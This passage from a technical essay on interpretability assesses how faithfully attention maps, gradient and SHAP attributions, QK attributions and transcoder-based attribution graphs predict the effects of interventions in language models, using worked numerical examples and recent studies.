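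The result is a good reason not to assume that increasing attention will help. It is weaker evidence about what attention maps show. An attention weight could accurately predict the harm from removing a token even if doubling the weight brought no benefit. Applying the same increase to every head could also help in some heads and hurt in others. The increase was verified only at a distance of five tokens, while many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90.

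Another experiment in the paper supports an explanation based on content. Inserting commas at likely clause boundaries harmed GPT-2's predictions less than inserting random tokens. At a distance of 80 tokens, the probability of the target word fell by 0.007 with the commas and by 0.029 with the random tokens. A new comma gives the model another position where it can compute and store information, whereas the attention bias only changes how much later positions take from existing ones. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function tokens matter through what the model computes at their positions.

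The paper also tested whether models in which attention fades faster with distance are worse at recalling a fact. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT recalled the right name in 84 percent of trials, compared with 58.5 percent for the smaller Llama. Attention faded more slowly in OPT, so its better recall fits the idea that attention matters, although the paper presents the result as the opposite of what attention would predict. Both models recalled the name more often at 80 tokens than at 10, even though their attention weights fell, which is stronger evidence against average attention as a predictor. This evidence is still uncertain, because changing the distance also changed the spacing between the competing facts.

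*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compared attention when models followed an instruction not to use a particular word and when they failed to, without changing any weights. In the hardest cases, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.012 when the models avoided using it and 0.011 when they used it. "Do not" received 0.006 either way. Someone comparing the two average attention maps could hardly tell which one came from the failures.

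That comparison averaged over heads, so it could have missed a single head that attends to the instruction and prevents the mistake. AT2 predicted the effects of ablations well only after learning how much weight to give each head. The failures in both 2026 papers are therefore better evidence about averaged attention than about the individual heads in a detailed map.

### Where gradient estimates go wrong

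A gradient gives the slope at one point, so it predicts small changes better than large ones. For a smooth curve, the error grows roughly with the square of the change, so a change ten times as large makes the estimate ten times as large but the error about a hundred times as large.

This fits Nanda's experience with attribution patching, which worked fairly well for a single head's output and badly for a whole residual stream. One head usually supplies a small part of the input to later layers, while replacing the stream changes all of it. If two pictures both use a single gradient, the one whose lines stand for single heads is therefore more likely to predict an intervention's effect correctly than the one whose lines stand for whole hidden states.

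Attention itself can also defeat a slope. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens and gives the first a weight of 0.98. A patch then lowers that token's score, before the softmax, by 4:

- slope of the weight = 0.98 × (1 − 0.98) ≈ 0.02 per unit of score
- estimated fall in the weight = 4 × 0.02 ≈ 0.08
- actual fall in the weight = 0.98 − 0.47 ≈ 0.51

The estimate is less than a sixth of the real change, because the softmax is almost flat when one token has nearly all the attention. A line based on this slope would be far too thin, although the connection determines where the head gets its information.

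Averaging the slope over five evenly spaced points from the old score to the new one raises the estimate to about 0.5, very close to the actual fall. EAP-IG improves on EAP in a similar way, although it blends whole prompts instead of single scores. EAP-IG did better than EAP in Hanna and colleagues' tests, but both are gradient-based, so this isn't evidence that either beats attention.

The choice of baseline can also make a correct score look wrong. Most learned features are inactive on any given word. Suppose an inactive feature has an average activation of 0.5 elsewhere, and the output rises by 2 for each unit of activation. Gradient × input gives these scores:

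- with a baseline of zero: (0 − 0) × 2 = 0
- with the average as the baseline: (0 − 0.5) × 2 = −1

Ablating the feature changes nothing, because its activation is already zero. The score of −1 instead correctly measures how the output differs from what it would be if the feature had its usual activation. In a picture, this feature would get a thick line even though there is no signal to cut.

### Attribution scores for learned features

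In October 2026, Xie and Al-Moubayed's *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* tested scores for learned features against the effects of real interventions. SHAP is a family of methods for calculating or estimating Shapley values. Xie and Al-Moubayed used a sparse autoencoder to find 32,768 features in layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, and trained two small classifiers (probes) to predict the sentiment of film reviews from these features.

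SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input then scored how much each feature contributed to a probe's output. To test the scores, the researchers changed one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured the effect on the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful". In one experiment, they increased the activations of 116 features at the last token and compared the effects with the scores from the more complex probe, a small neural network:

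| Method | Rank correlation with the size of the effect | Rank correlation with its direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Gradient × input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

Only the first two correlations with size were statistically significant. The three methods agreed with one another (rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) much better than with the interventions. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between attribution methods is no substitute for an intervention. This is a good reason not to trust a graph merely because a second attribution method produces a similar one.

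The poor result on direction has a more ordinary explanation, though. These scores were averages over 2,000 test sentences. For the simpler, linear probe, each average score is equal to:

- the feature's weight in the probe × (its average activation in the test sentences − its average activation in 100 background sentences)

Both sets of sentences come from the same collection of reviews, so the difference between their averages, including its sign, is mostly due to chance. The weight alone predicted direction much better, with a correlation of 0.41. It is the more natural predictor here because the experiment adds activation, and the weight indicates which way added activation should push.

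Scores for individual sentences avoid this problem. Among the features active in a sentence, these scores correlated only weakly with the direction of an ablation's effect, averaging 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the other probe. These correlations are the relevant ones for a picture of one prompt, because an average over many prompts could have the wrong sign for that prompt.

In a further test, which used edits with a known effect, SHAP was much better at finding the features behind something present in a sentence than behind something missing. When Xie and Al-Moubayed added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked a feature that the edit had changed above a random one 79 percent of the time. When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, the figure was 52 percent, which is about chance. They suspect that a deletion spreads small changes over many features.

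None of this shows how well attribution would work on GPT-2's own output. The interventions test GPT-2, but the scores explain the probes, which can rely on features that GPT-2 doesn't use to choose between "wonderful" and "awful". The scores therefore link features to a separate classifier, whereas an attribution graph traces the model's own path to a logit. The study also has no attention map to compare with.

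### Following influence through written reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning, a sentence in the prompt can affect the answer through the intermediate reasoning steps. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, built a method called CAGE to trace these indirect effects. The nodes in their attribution graphs are words or sentences, rather than the features used in graphs from replacement models.

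CAGE starts with any method that scores how much each earlier sentence affected a new one. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. Suppose a model writes one step of reasoning and then an answer, with these influences:

- on the step: 0.8 from the first sentence of the prompt and 0.2 from the second
- on the answer: 0.7 from the step, 0.1 from the first sentence and 0.2 from the second

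Direct influence alone puts the second sentence ahead. CAGE also follows the influence that passes through the step:

- first sentence: 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.66
- second sentence: 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.34

CAGE's calculation resembles attention rollout, applied to sentences instead of layers. To test it, Walker and Ewetz overwrote the prompt's sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured how quickly the original output became less likely. CAGE outperformed the usual method of adding up direct influences in all 40 comparisons on two datasets, and in all 40 further comparisons on mathematics problems.

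CAGE's perfect record is less surprising than it sounds, because the first 40 comparisons are far from independent. They combine five scoring methods, two models, two datasets and two closely related measures. The average improvement was 11 percent, and some wins were tiny, such as 0.184 against 0.185. Still, CAGE never lost, which is good evidence that a picture of reasoning should include the intermediate steps.

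The 40 wins don't show whether attention or attribution is better, because both sides of each comparison use the same underlying scores. The individual results do allow some comparison between scoring methods. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on multi-step questions, CAGE scored 0.412 with integrated gradients, 0.418 with integrated gradients multiplied by attention, and 0.307 with scores from removing sentences (lower is better).

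Multiplying by attention didn't help here, unlike in Liu and colleagues' tests. One likely reason is that Walker and Ewetz first added up attention over all heads and layers, so important and unimportant heads counted equally. The strong result for removal scores also deserves less weight, because that method overwrites sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, exactly as the test does.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, June 2026) compares a method based on attention with others based on removals. The paper's own method, AttriCoT, removes each sentence or step in turn and measures how much less likely every later step becomes. A linear model turns these effects into a score for each pair of steps. AttriCoT needs about one forward pass per step, because each pass measures the effect on all later steps.

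They tested each method by removing up to 20 percent of the earlier steps, from the highest-scoring down, and measuring how much less likely a later step became. On school mathematics problems, these were the results for two of the four models, with higher numbers better:

| Method | 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Llama | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231 | 167 |
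| Masking one sentence at a time, from *Thought Anchors* | 196 | 161 |
| Best result from asking a language model to rank the steps | 136 | 72 |
| Best result from changing attention in one layer | 107 | 58 |

Across all four models, the attention method scored 35 to 51 percent as high as AttriCoT. Unlike an attention map, the method sets the attention weights on a step to zero in a single layer, then uses a shallow network to estimate the effect on the output. It misses any information from the step that reaches other positions through earlier or later layers. The comparison shows that cutting attention in one layer is a poor substitute for removing a step.

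AttriCoT also had an advantage in this test because Wei and colleagues used removals both to fit its scores and to judge them. The test is reasonable if a viewer wants to know what would happen without a certain step, but it doesn't show that AttriCoT would do as well at predicting the effect of rewriting a step or patching the model's internal values.

### What the thickness of a line can mean

Of these studies, only those by Jain and Wallace, Serrano and Smith, and Liu and colleagues scored both plain attention and gradients on the same removals. None of them used a model that writes text, but their results suggest a way to improve a picture of one. For each head and each pair of tokens, the picture's maker can multiply the attention weight by the gradient of the answer's logit with respect to that weight. This takes one backward pass, and in the two-token head it gives the correct widths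 of 0.09 and 0.40. The picture needs two line colours, one for support and one for opposition, and a caption that names the answer, because the gradient depends on the answer.

Most of the tests check only the order or the sign of the scores, so they don't justify the common assumption that a line twice as thick stands for twice the effect. Squaring every attention weight, for example, would change the line widths greatly but leave Kendall's τ unchanged. A few levels of thickness, such as weak, medium and strong, would match the evidence better than a continuous scale.

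The combined effect of cutting several lines may also differ from the sum of their separate effects. Serrano and Smith often had to remove many items before a decision changed, perhaps because other items carried the same information. Cutting one thick line can therefore have little effect even when cutting it together with another has a large one. The maker of a picture can avoid most of this guesswork for the few thickest lines by cutting each one alone, then each pair, and printing the measured changes beside them. This takes 55 forward passes for ten lines.

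## Whether a graph can leave out why attention moved the information

For the two-token head, line widths of 0.09 and 0.40 are correct only while the attention weights stay fixed. In a real model, the weights change when a token disappears. Suppose a researcher masks token A so that the head can't attend to it. The softmax makes the remaining weights add up to 1 again, so B's weight rises from 0.1 to 1. The head's contribution to the answer's logit changes as follows:

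- before: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.49
- after: 1 × 4 = 4.00

A contributed +0.09 to the logit, so a viewer of the graph would expect the logit to fall by 0.09 without A. Instead it rises by 3.51. A's content added 0.09, but A also took nine tenths of the attention, which kept out 0.9 × 4 = 3.60 of B's content. Neither the attention map nor the contribution graph shows this loss.

A different slope at least gets the direction right. The maker of the picture can ask how the logit responds to a token's attention score, before the softmax, rather than to its weight:

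- slope for a token = its attention weight × (the effect of its content at full weight − the head's current contribution)
- for A: 0.9 × (0.1 − 0.49) ≈ −0.35
- for B: 0.1 × (4 − 0.49) ≈ +0.35

The minus sign correctly shows that more attention to A would make the answer worse, but the slope doesn't show why A had such a high score.

### What each picture leaves out

The reason an attention head moved a piece of information lies in its QK half, while its OV half does the copying. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes both halves in terms of features. In a copying head, OV turns a feature for a word in the input into a feature for outputting that word. An induction head has the same kind of OV, but its QK gives more attention to tokens that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. Two heads can therefore copy in the same way but select what to copy for different reasons.

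An attention map shows the weights that QK produced, but not which information at the two positions produced them or what OV then copied. Ameisen and colleagues fix the attention weights when they build attribution graphs from a replacement model, so their graphs show what information moved, "but not why the model moved that information". Placing an attention map beside the graph doesn't fill this gap, since the map doesn't show the reason either.

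Newer graphs often also leave out why attention moved the information. Mazur and colleagues also held the attention weights fixed in their image generator, and they call explaining those weights "a separate, harder problem".

### Two graphs that miss the interesting step

Ameisen and colleagues published two examples in which their method fails. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has edges from features for "Sally" to features for saying "Sally", and to the logit. It shows that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not why attention moved information from that word rather than from "visiting" or "sad", which also appeared earlier.

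The model most likely chose "Sally" because that word followed "Aunt" earlier in the prompt, which now ends with "Aunt" again. This match happens in attention's query-key (QK) computation, so the graph has no edge for it. Earlier researchers had already explained this kind of copying in very small models, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph could be seen as a step backwards.

The other example is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Claude answers "B". The graph traces the answer to the letter B in the list and to a feature that is active on the tokens after it. The graph doesn't show why the model chose B over the other options.

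The researchers investigated further and found three features that seemed to be active on correct answers to multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features mattered. They say that for many prompts, fixed attention makes their graphs "essentially useless". They don't say what share of prompts is affected, so it's hard to tell how often a viewer will run into the problem.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

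In *Progress on Attention* (spring 2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues said their biggest remaining question was why attention heads attend where they do. They had tried to train pairs of query and key features that would together reproduce a head's attention pattern. Some pairs were easy to interpret, such as one for induction on surnames. But the pairs reproduced the patterns accurately only when too many were active at once, and about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction.

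Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published a simpler method that July. An attention score is a product of a query and a key, and each of these is a linear function of the residual stream. If the stream at each position is a sum of features, the score splits into one term for every pair of features:

- term for a pair = activation of the query-side feature × activation of the key-side feature × how strongly the head's QK matches the two

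These terms, together with others for biases and for whatever the features fail to capture, add up exactly to the score. Kamath and colleagues call them QK attributions. Here is an invented case with two features at each position and activations in brackets:

| Query-side feature | Key-side feature | Strength of match | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| After "Aunt" (2) | Name of an aunt (1.5) | 1 | 3.0 |
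| After "Aunt" (2) | Any first name (1) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Sadness (1) | Name of an aunt (1.5) | 0 | 0 |
| Sadness (1) | Any first name (1) | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The score is 3.5, mostly because the head matches "Aunt" with the name of an aunt. With 100 active features at each position, the table would have 10,000 rows, so the researchers sort the terms by size and read the largest.

They also need to know which heads matter for a given edge. For this they calculate head loadings, which divide the part of an edge that passes through attention among the heads that carried it:

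- a head's loading = activation of the source feature × activation of the target feature × how strongly the head's OV turns the source into the target × attention weight

This is impractical for the edges in Ameisen and colleagues' graphs, which can span many layers. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a signal has 13 options at each layer, since it can pass through one of the heads or bypass them all. Crossing five layers therefore gives 13⁵ = 371,293 possible routes. To avoid this, Kamath and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer.

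The drawback of this repair is that, without transcoders, effects that pass through MLPs are no longer linear, so the edges representing them may describe only small changes around one prompt. The researchers also tried methods that add learned features for the attention layers, but errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs.

### What the new graphs recovered

For "Aunt Sally", the new method found the missing match. Some heads carried information about "Aunt" to the position of "Sally" by matching features for first names with features for titles that come before a name, such as "Aunt" or "Mr." At the end of the prompt, other heads attended to names in general, and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular, and copied "Sally".

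To test this, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where the chosen heads used them as keys. Claude stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts. This is good evidence for the QK explanation, because the intervention changed why the heads attended without directly changing what they could copy.

However, the researchers had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 percent of the heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", later heads compensate. When they held the other heads' attention patterns fixed, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many heads.

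In the World War II question, the attention heads that selected the answer matched "correct answer" features at the options with features for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. They also tended, more weakly, to attend to correct answers in any context. To test this account, the researchers suppressed the "correct answer" features at option B and added them at A or C, and they report that the results supported it.

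In the most informative case, which the old method would have made look almost trivial, Claude answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both prompts, the important features at the colour word received strong input from features at "banana". These inputs varied somewhat between prompts, but not in a way that explained the different answers.

The difference was in the heads that carried the edges. In what Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads, pairing "banana" with "yellow" raised the attention score, and pairing it with "red" lowered it. Discordance heads showed the opposite pattern. When the researchers replaced "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

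The same heads helped distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. The researchers found no clear evidence in either task that the model first worked out the right answer and then compared it with the one in the question. An edge that adds up the contributions of all the heads wouldn't show which group of heads had carried the information.

### Why the correct answer is marked as correct

QK attributions explain how the model finds an option marked "correct", but not how it decides that 1945 is correct. Kamath and colleagues traced the "correct answer" features back to features for 1945 and for the end of World War II, but error nodes hid the rest of the path. The new graph is progress because the unexplained part is now at an earlier step, but it still doesn't fully explain how Claude knew the answer.

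*correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* reports an experiment on Llama 3 models that also suggests "correct answer" features can't be the whole explanation. When the options come before the question, a model can't mark "1945" as correct as it reads it, because no information flows back from later tokens. A 70-billion-parameter model still answered 91.8 percent of a set of easy science questions correctly in this order, compared with 98.6 percent when the question came first.

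In three combinations of model and task, nearly the same heads contributed most directly to the answer in both formats. This makes it less likely that the models relied mainly on "correct answer" features even when the question came first. But the same heads could have attended for different reasons in each format, because a list of heads doesn't show what their QK circuits matched. The experiment also didn't test Claude, the model in which Kamath and colleagues had intervened on the features themselves.

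### Competition between tokens

QK attributions explain a token's attention score, but the model uses the attention weight, which also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. In the two-token head, a feature that added 2 to the scores of both A and B could have the largest attribution for either token. It would not change the weights, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores.

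Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms, including negative ones, for every position, but they have to search by hand for the ones that kept a head from attending elsewhere. They also left out the effect of position. If a story mentions two aunts, the model may need to prefer the more recent one, and their account of "Aunt Sally" doesn't cover how it would.

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) account directly for the competition for attention. Their method, ACC++, splits each earlier component's output into the directions that a head's QK matrix responds to. It uses integrated gradients to estimate how much each piece raised the post-softmax attention weight. It then removes the pieces, starting with the largest contribution, until the weight falls below a threshold, and repeats the process for the earlier heads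 it has found. It needs only one forward pass of the model and no replacement model.

On the task in which a model must work out whether Mary or John received the drink, the ACC++ graphs for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 had 215 edges on average, compared with 7,086 for an earlier version of the method. In GPT-2 Small, the number fell from 639 to 154. The softmax is one reason for the drop, and another is that ACC++ defines the pieces more narrowly.

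Franco and colleagues then had a language model label the pieces. In GPT-2 Small, 63 percent of the labels fitted the relevant texts better than random ones, but in Gemma 2 only 31 percent did. A label can pass this test and still be vague. An ACC++ edge represents what made a head attend rather than what the head copied, so a viewer would still need another graph to see the copied content.

Other researchers, including Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), are looking for simpler units within QK. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, they say the field still lacks tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token. They split the query-key space into a few interpretable directions at a time.

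### Looking at whole heads in HeadVis

An explanation of one attention weight may not hold for the same head on other texts. HeadVis, which Luger and colleagues built at Anthropic, lets researchers check this by showing a head's attention patterns on many texts. For any pair of tokens, it can also list the QK attributions and the corresponding OV attributions, which show what the head copied.

In one simple example, a head that helps with rhyme attended from the end of "gleam" in a poem to the line break after "dream". This connection would look meaningless on an attention map. The QK attributions showed that the head had matched the vowel sound in "gleam" with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV attributions showed that it then copied the line break, much as an ordinary induction head copies a word.

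A head near the start of the model was harder to explain. Earlier work had found that it helps measure the width of a line of text. HeadVis showed that it also connects the pieces of a long word to each other, and does the same for the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The attributions suggested a simple rule that covered all years from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues tried different years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. The attention patterns and attributions had given no sign of this limit, and the researchers don't explain it.

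Luger and colleagues also returned to a head that had selected the answer to the multiple-choice question. None of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It seemed to find whatever content the model had marked as relevant and was about to repeat, including the sentiment of a text or the next speaker in a dialogue. These cases used different features, which may also be why the Llama models could use the same heads in both question formats. The researchers think the head performs one general function, but they can't yet describe it precisely enough to test.

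The hardest case was an attention head that often attends to things that don't belong. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, although one was foreign. In 98 percent of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any other city. The pattern was much less clear in ordinary text.

This is the head that attended to the word "a" because of information about Zambia. Its attention from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" had a weight of 0.87. Replacing Ivory Coast with Zambia lowered the weight to 0.08, as the researchers expected for a country that belongs. The median for the other 51 African countries, which are also out of place, was only 0.27. So being out of place seems to raise the weight, but it doesn't explain why the weight from "Ivory" was so high.

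HeadVis has the same limitation as QK attributions, because Luger and colleagues studied one pair of tokens at a time. A head might attend to one kind of token when it is present and to another kind otherwise, and they wouldn't see that rule in a single pair. The public tool also does less than the one they used, because they released the interface but users have to build the server that calculates new attributions. Lin and Chanin's announcement of the public HeadVis pages describes attention lines and summary statistics, so viewers still have to work out the reasons for attention themselves.

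### When one head is the wrong unit

A single head may also be the wrong unit to label. Jermyn and colleagues trained features that could each use a mixture of heads, then compared them with features restricted to one head. The restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. This suggests that models spread some attention behaviours over several heads, although Luger and colleagues say they have no confirmed example in a real language model.

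*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) shows that one edge can combine the effects of many attention heads. In GPT-2, it took more than 40 heads to account for 80 percent of the attribution behind one edge. After further training made attention sparser, it took five. In the sparser model, it also took 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens to account for 90 percent of the attribution over ten graphs. Its pictures are easier to read, but the retrained model may not compute its answers in the same way as the original.

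Another approach replaces the attention layers with more readable parts, as transcoders do for MLPs. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) does this with units called Lorsa. In a two-layer model, Lorsa units and transcoders together gave a clear graph of induction, including the pairs of features behind the attention scores, but the model was too small to show much else.

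The Qwen3 graphs that Lin and colleagues added to Neuronpedia use the same units in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Users can click an attention node to see which pairs of features made it attend from one position to another. But each Lorsa unit can write in only one direction, so a head that copies many words becomes many separate nodes. Luger and colleagues point out that the QK side of these units is still complex, so the reasons for attention may be as hard to read as in the original heads.

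## Whether the replacement model computes in the same way as the original

Lorsa units and transcoders are replacements trained to imitate part of a model. A graph built from them can lead to the right answer on every prompt and still show steps that the original model doesn't take.

Suppose the original copies its input x to an intermediate value b and then computes its answer as c = 3b. The stand-in also copies x to b, but it computes the answer straight from the input, as c = 3x. With x = 2, both have b = 2 and c = 6, and they match on every other input too. They differ only when somebody sets b to 0:

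- original: c = 3 × 0 = 0
- stand-in: c = 3 × 2 = 6

A correct graph of the replacement model has no edge from b to c, so it would mislead anyone who used it to predict what happens in the original. Comparing the two models' answers or their values of b could not reveal this difference.

Ameisen and colleagues call the missing property mechanistic faithfulness, meaning that the two models respond alike when disturbed in the same way. They train their transcoders to match the output of every MLP, which excludes stand-ins that get only the final answer right. But the stand-in above also matches at every step. They accept that even a transcoder with no error on its training texts might have learned different mechanisms, so they test for this after training.

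The exact match between the local replacement model and the original on a single prompt is no evidence either way, because the error nodes guarantee it. Imagine that an MLP outputs 10 on some prompt, and that one transcoder imitates this with 7 while a useless one outputs 0. The error nodes supply the missing 3 and 10. Then a researcher suppresses an earlier feature, and the true output falls to 4:

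| | On the prompt | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Original MLP | 10 | 4 |
| Decent transcoder plus its error node | 7 + 3 = 10 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Useless transcoder plus its error node | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 10 = 10 |

The error nodes keep their old values, so the quality of the transcoder becomes visible only after the change.

### Three checks from 2025

In the simplest check by Ameisen and colleagues, the replacement model's top token matched the original's on about 50 percent of prompts. This check used the largest transcoder for their 18-layer model and no error nodes. The prompts were short passages from a public dataset, such as one that ends "depending on how images are" and continues with "projected". To exclude tokens that are too easy to predict, the researchers kept only passages where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence.

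Guessing would almost never produce a match, so a 50 percent match rate shows that the features capture a lot. But on the other half of these prompts, the features alone lead to a different answer. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which most of the well-known graphs rely on, left a normalised error of 21.7 percent in the MLP outputs, compared with 11.5 percent for the 18-layer model's.

The researchers also tested whether influence in the graph predicts the effects of ablation. To measure one node's influence on another, they dropped the signs of the edges and rescaled the edges into each node to add up to 1. They then multiplied the edges along each path and added up the paths, much as attention rollout does. For 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graphs and recorded how much the later features changed. The rank correlation between influence and effect was 0.72, and few pairs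 had a large value for one and none for the other. A feature's influence on the answer also predicted how much ablating it changed the model's output, and it was a better predictor than direct edges or the size of the feature's activation.

This is good evidence that the graphs can rank connections by strength. But the test ignores signs, so a graph could show excitation where the model has inhibition without lowering its score. Part of the agreement is also to be expected, because experiments with frozen attention are "nearly forced" to confirm direct edges, as they were for the acronym. A separate correlation for pairs of features linked only through other features would be more informative.

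The most demanding check disturbed the whole state of the model. The researchers added a vector to the residual stream at one token position in both the original model and the local replacement model, then compared the resulting changes in the two models at each later layer. One layer after the disturbance, the cosine similarity between the changes was about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions), and the normalised squared error was about 0.4.

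Those two figures are consistent. If the replacement model's change has the right length but a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the original's, the normalized squared error is 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4. So after one layer, the replacement model gets the size of the change roughly right, but the direction is already off by about 37 degrees.

The errors compound over later layers. The direction drifts gradually, but the size can become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation is the cause, because the original model divides by a vector's current size, which would dampen a large disturbance.

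Larger transcoders were slightly worse at predicting the direction of a change and clearly worse at predicting its size, even though they imitated the MLP outputs better. A transcoder that imitates the outputs more closely therefore doesn't necessarily compute them in a more similar way. Separate transcoders for each layer did about as well on direction, but errors built up slightly faster in the largest ones. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their graphs predict effects a few layers away reasonably well and distant effects much worse. This is a problem for a picture whose main appeal is that it shows a long path from the first word to the answer.

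### How the successful experiments were chosen

The case studies of acronyms and addition look better than this last check would suggest, partly because the researchers usually picked the range of layers with the largest effect, as they did for the acronym. Choosing the best of many attempts is a sensible way to find out whether a feature can matter, but it exaggerates the feature's importance and makes a wrong prediction more likely to look right.

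The researchers also often had to set features to negative values, as they did with the acronym and the sum, before the answer changed. A transcoder feature is always zero or positive, so no text could give it a negative value. If a graph had captured the whole mechanism, setting the features to zero should have been enough to change the answer.

The researchers call their validation "very coarse" and say a graph would ideally predict the effect of changing any feature at any layer. Their experiments would come closer to that if they fixed the layer and strength of the changes in advance and counted the failures.

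### The chain behind "Copenhagen"

For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the replacement model may have the wrong mechanism. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contains Copenhagen features that activate a Denmark feature. This leads Copenhagen and Denmark features to keep strengthening each other through the layers. The cross-layer transcoder's graph is shorter, has Copenhagen features only at layer 1, and doesn't show this mutual reinforcement.

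A real model could plausibly have such a chain, because old information in the residual stream fades unless later layers write it again. The vectors there tend to grow from layer to layer, and each component divides by their size before it reads them. But the graph with the chain also comes from a replacement model, so it isn't proof that the original works this way. Ameisen and colleagues say only that the cross-layer version is unfaithful to the extent that the original has the chain too.

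A researcher could help settle the question by suppressing the Denmark signal halfway through the original model and checking whether the Copenhagen signal weakens in later layers. It should weaken if the model uses a true chain, and stay the same if all the information came directly from layer 1, just as c stays the same in the stand-in that skips b.

Training rewards this kind of shortcut. The penalty for activity roughly counts active features, so one feature that writes to seven layers incurs a much smaller penalty than a chain of seven features. *Cross-Layer TopK* shows how this affects a transcoder for the 36-layer Qwen3-8B. The transcoder could distribute its 360 active features freely across the layers, an average of 10 per layer. It used about 14 in layer 3, although that layer is easy to imitate, and only 0.9 in layer 36. Features from earlier layers supply part of the last layers'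 output. The paper credits Georg Lange and others with observing that early features can write to all later layers with little extra penalty.

On a typical token, a graph from this transcoder would show at most about one active feature in the final layer, where the original model still runs a full MLP. A viewer could easily conclude that the model had finished its computation by that layer.

Researchers accept the shortcut because using a single feature avoids the risk of a broken chain. If one feature is missing from a chain of seven, they can't trace the path any further back.

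### Features that matter because they are off

Ameisen and colleagues' graphs include only features active on the prompt, but sometimes an answer depends on a feature staying off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found that features for well-known people and things suppress "can't answer" features. If a question mentions Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features stay off and the model answers.

In a made-up example, a "can't answer" feature receives +3 because the prompt is a question and −5 from the Michael Jordan features. Its pre-activation is −2, which is below its threshold, so its activation is 0. The graph therefore has no node for the feature and no edge for the −5, even though without the −5 the pre-activation would be 3 and the model might decline to answer.

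This gap matters most when a model makes something up. To explain the mistake, a researcher needs to know what kept the "can't answer" features off, but the graph doesn't show those features.

Nobody can add all the missing nodes, because tens of millions of features are inactive on any prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found the relevant ones by comparing questions about Michael Jordan with questions about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looking for features that were active in only some of them. This works well when the researcher already suspects which contrast matters. But attribution graphs normally need only one prompt and no hypothesis, and this method gives up that advantage, one of their main ones over patching. Ameisen and colleagues also suggest looking for inactive features that a single ablation would switch on, which might not require a second prompt.

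### What replacement and completeness scores measure

The replacement score counts only influence on the answer that starts at the input words rather than at an error node. Researchers often report it with a completeness score, which is based on the share of each node's direct input that comes from anything other than an error node. The completeness score is the average of these shares, with more weight on influential nodes.

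In a tiny graph, the answer's logit might receive 3 from a feature and −1 from an error node, and the feature might receive 2 from a word and 2 from another error node. Ignoring signs, three quarters of the logit's input and half of the feature's input come from non-error nodes. The replacement score is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, because it counts only influence that avoids error nodes along the whole path. The completeness score can't be lower than 0.5, because it averages the two fractions.

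*Cross-Layer TopK* compared several ways of limiting the number of active features. All the scores in this table are averages over the same 100 prompts, and the last column shows how much of the variation in the MLP outputs the transcoder failed to reproduce:

| How the transcoder limits active features | Active features per token | Replacement score | Completeness score | Variation not reproduced |
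|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number in every layer | 360 | 0.577 | 0.894 | 27.6% |
| Learned thresholds | 452 | 0.589 | 0.897 | 32.2% |
| One total shared between layers | 360 | 0.617 | 0.902 | 27.1% |

The best method (the bottom row) explains about 90 percent of the input at a typical step but only 62 percent of the influence from the words to the answer. The losses compound, so losing a tenth at each of five steps would leave 59 percent.

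Learned thresholds, the kind Ameisen and colleagues used, gave the worst imitation of the MLPs but the second-best replacement score. The paper attributes this to the larger number of active features, which give influence more routes around the error nodes. Letting more features be active could therefore raise the score without improving the imitation.

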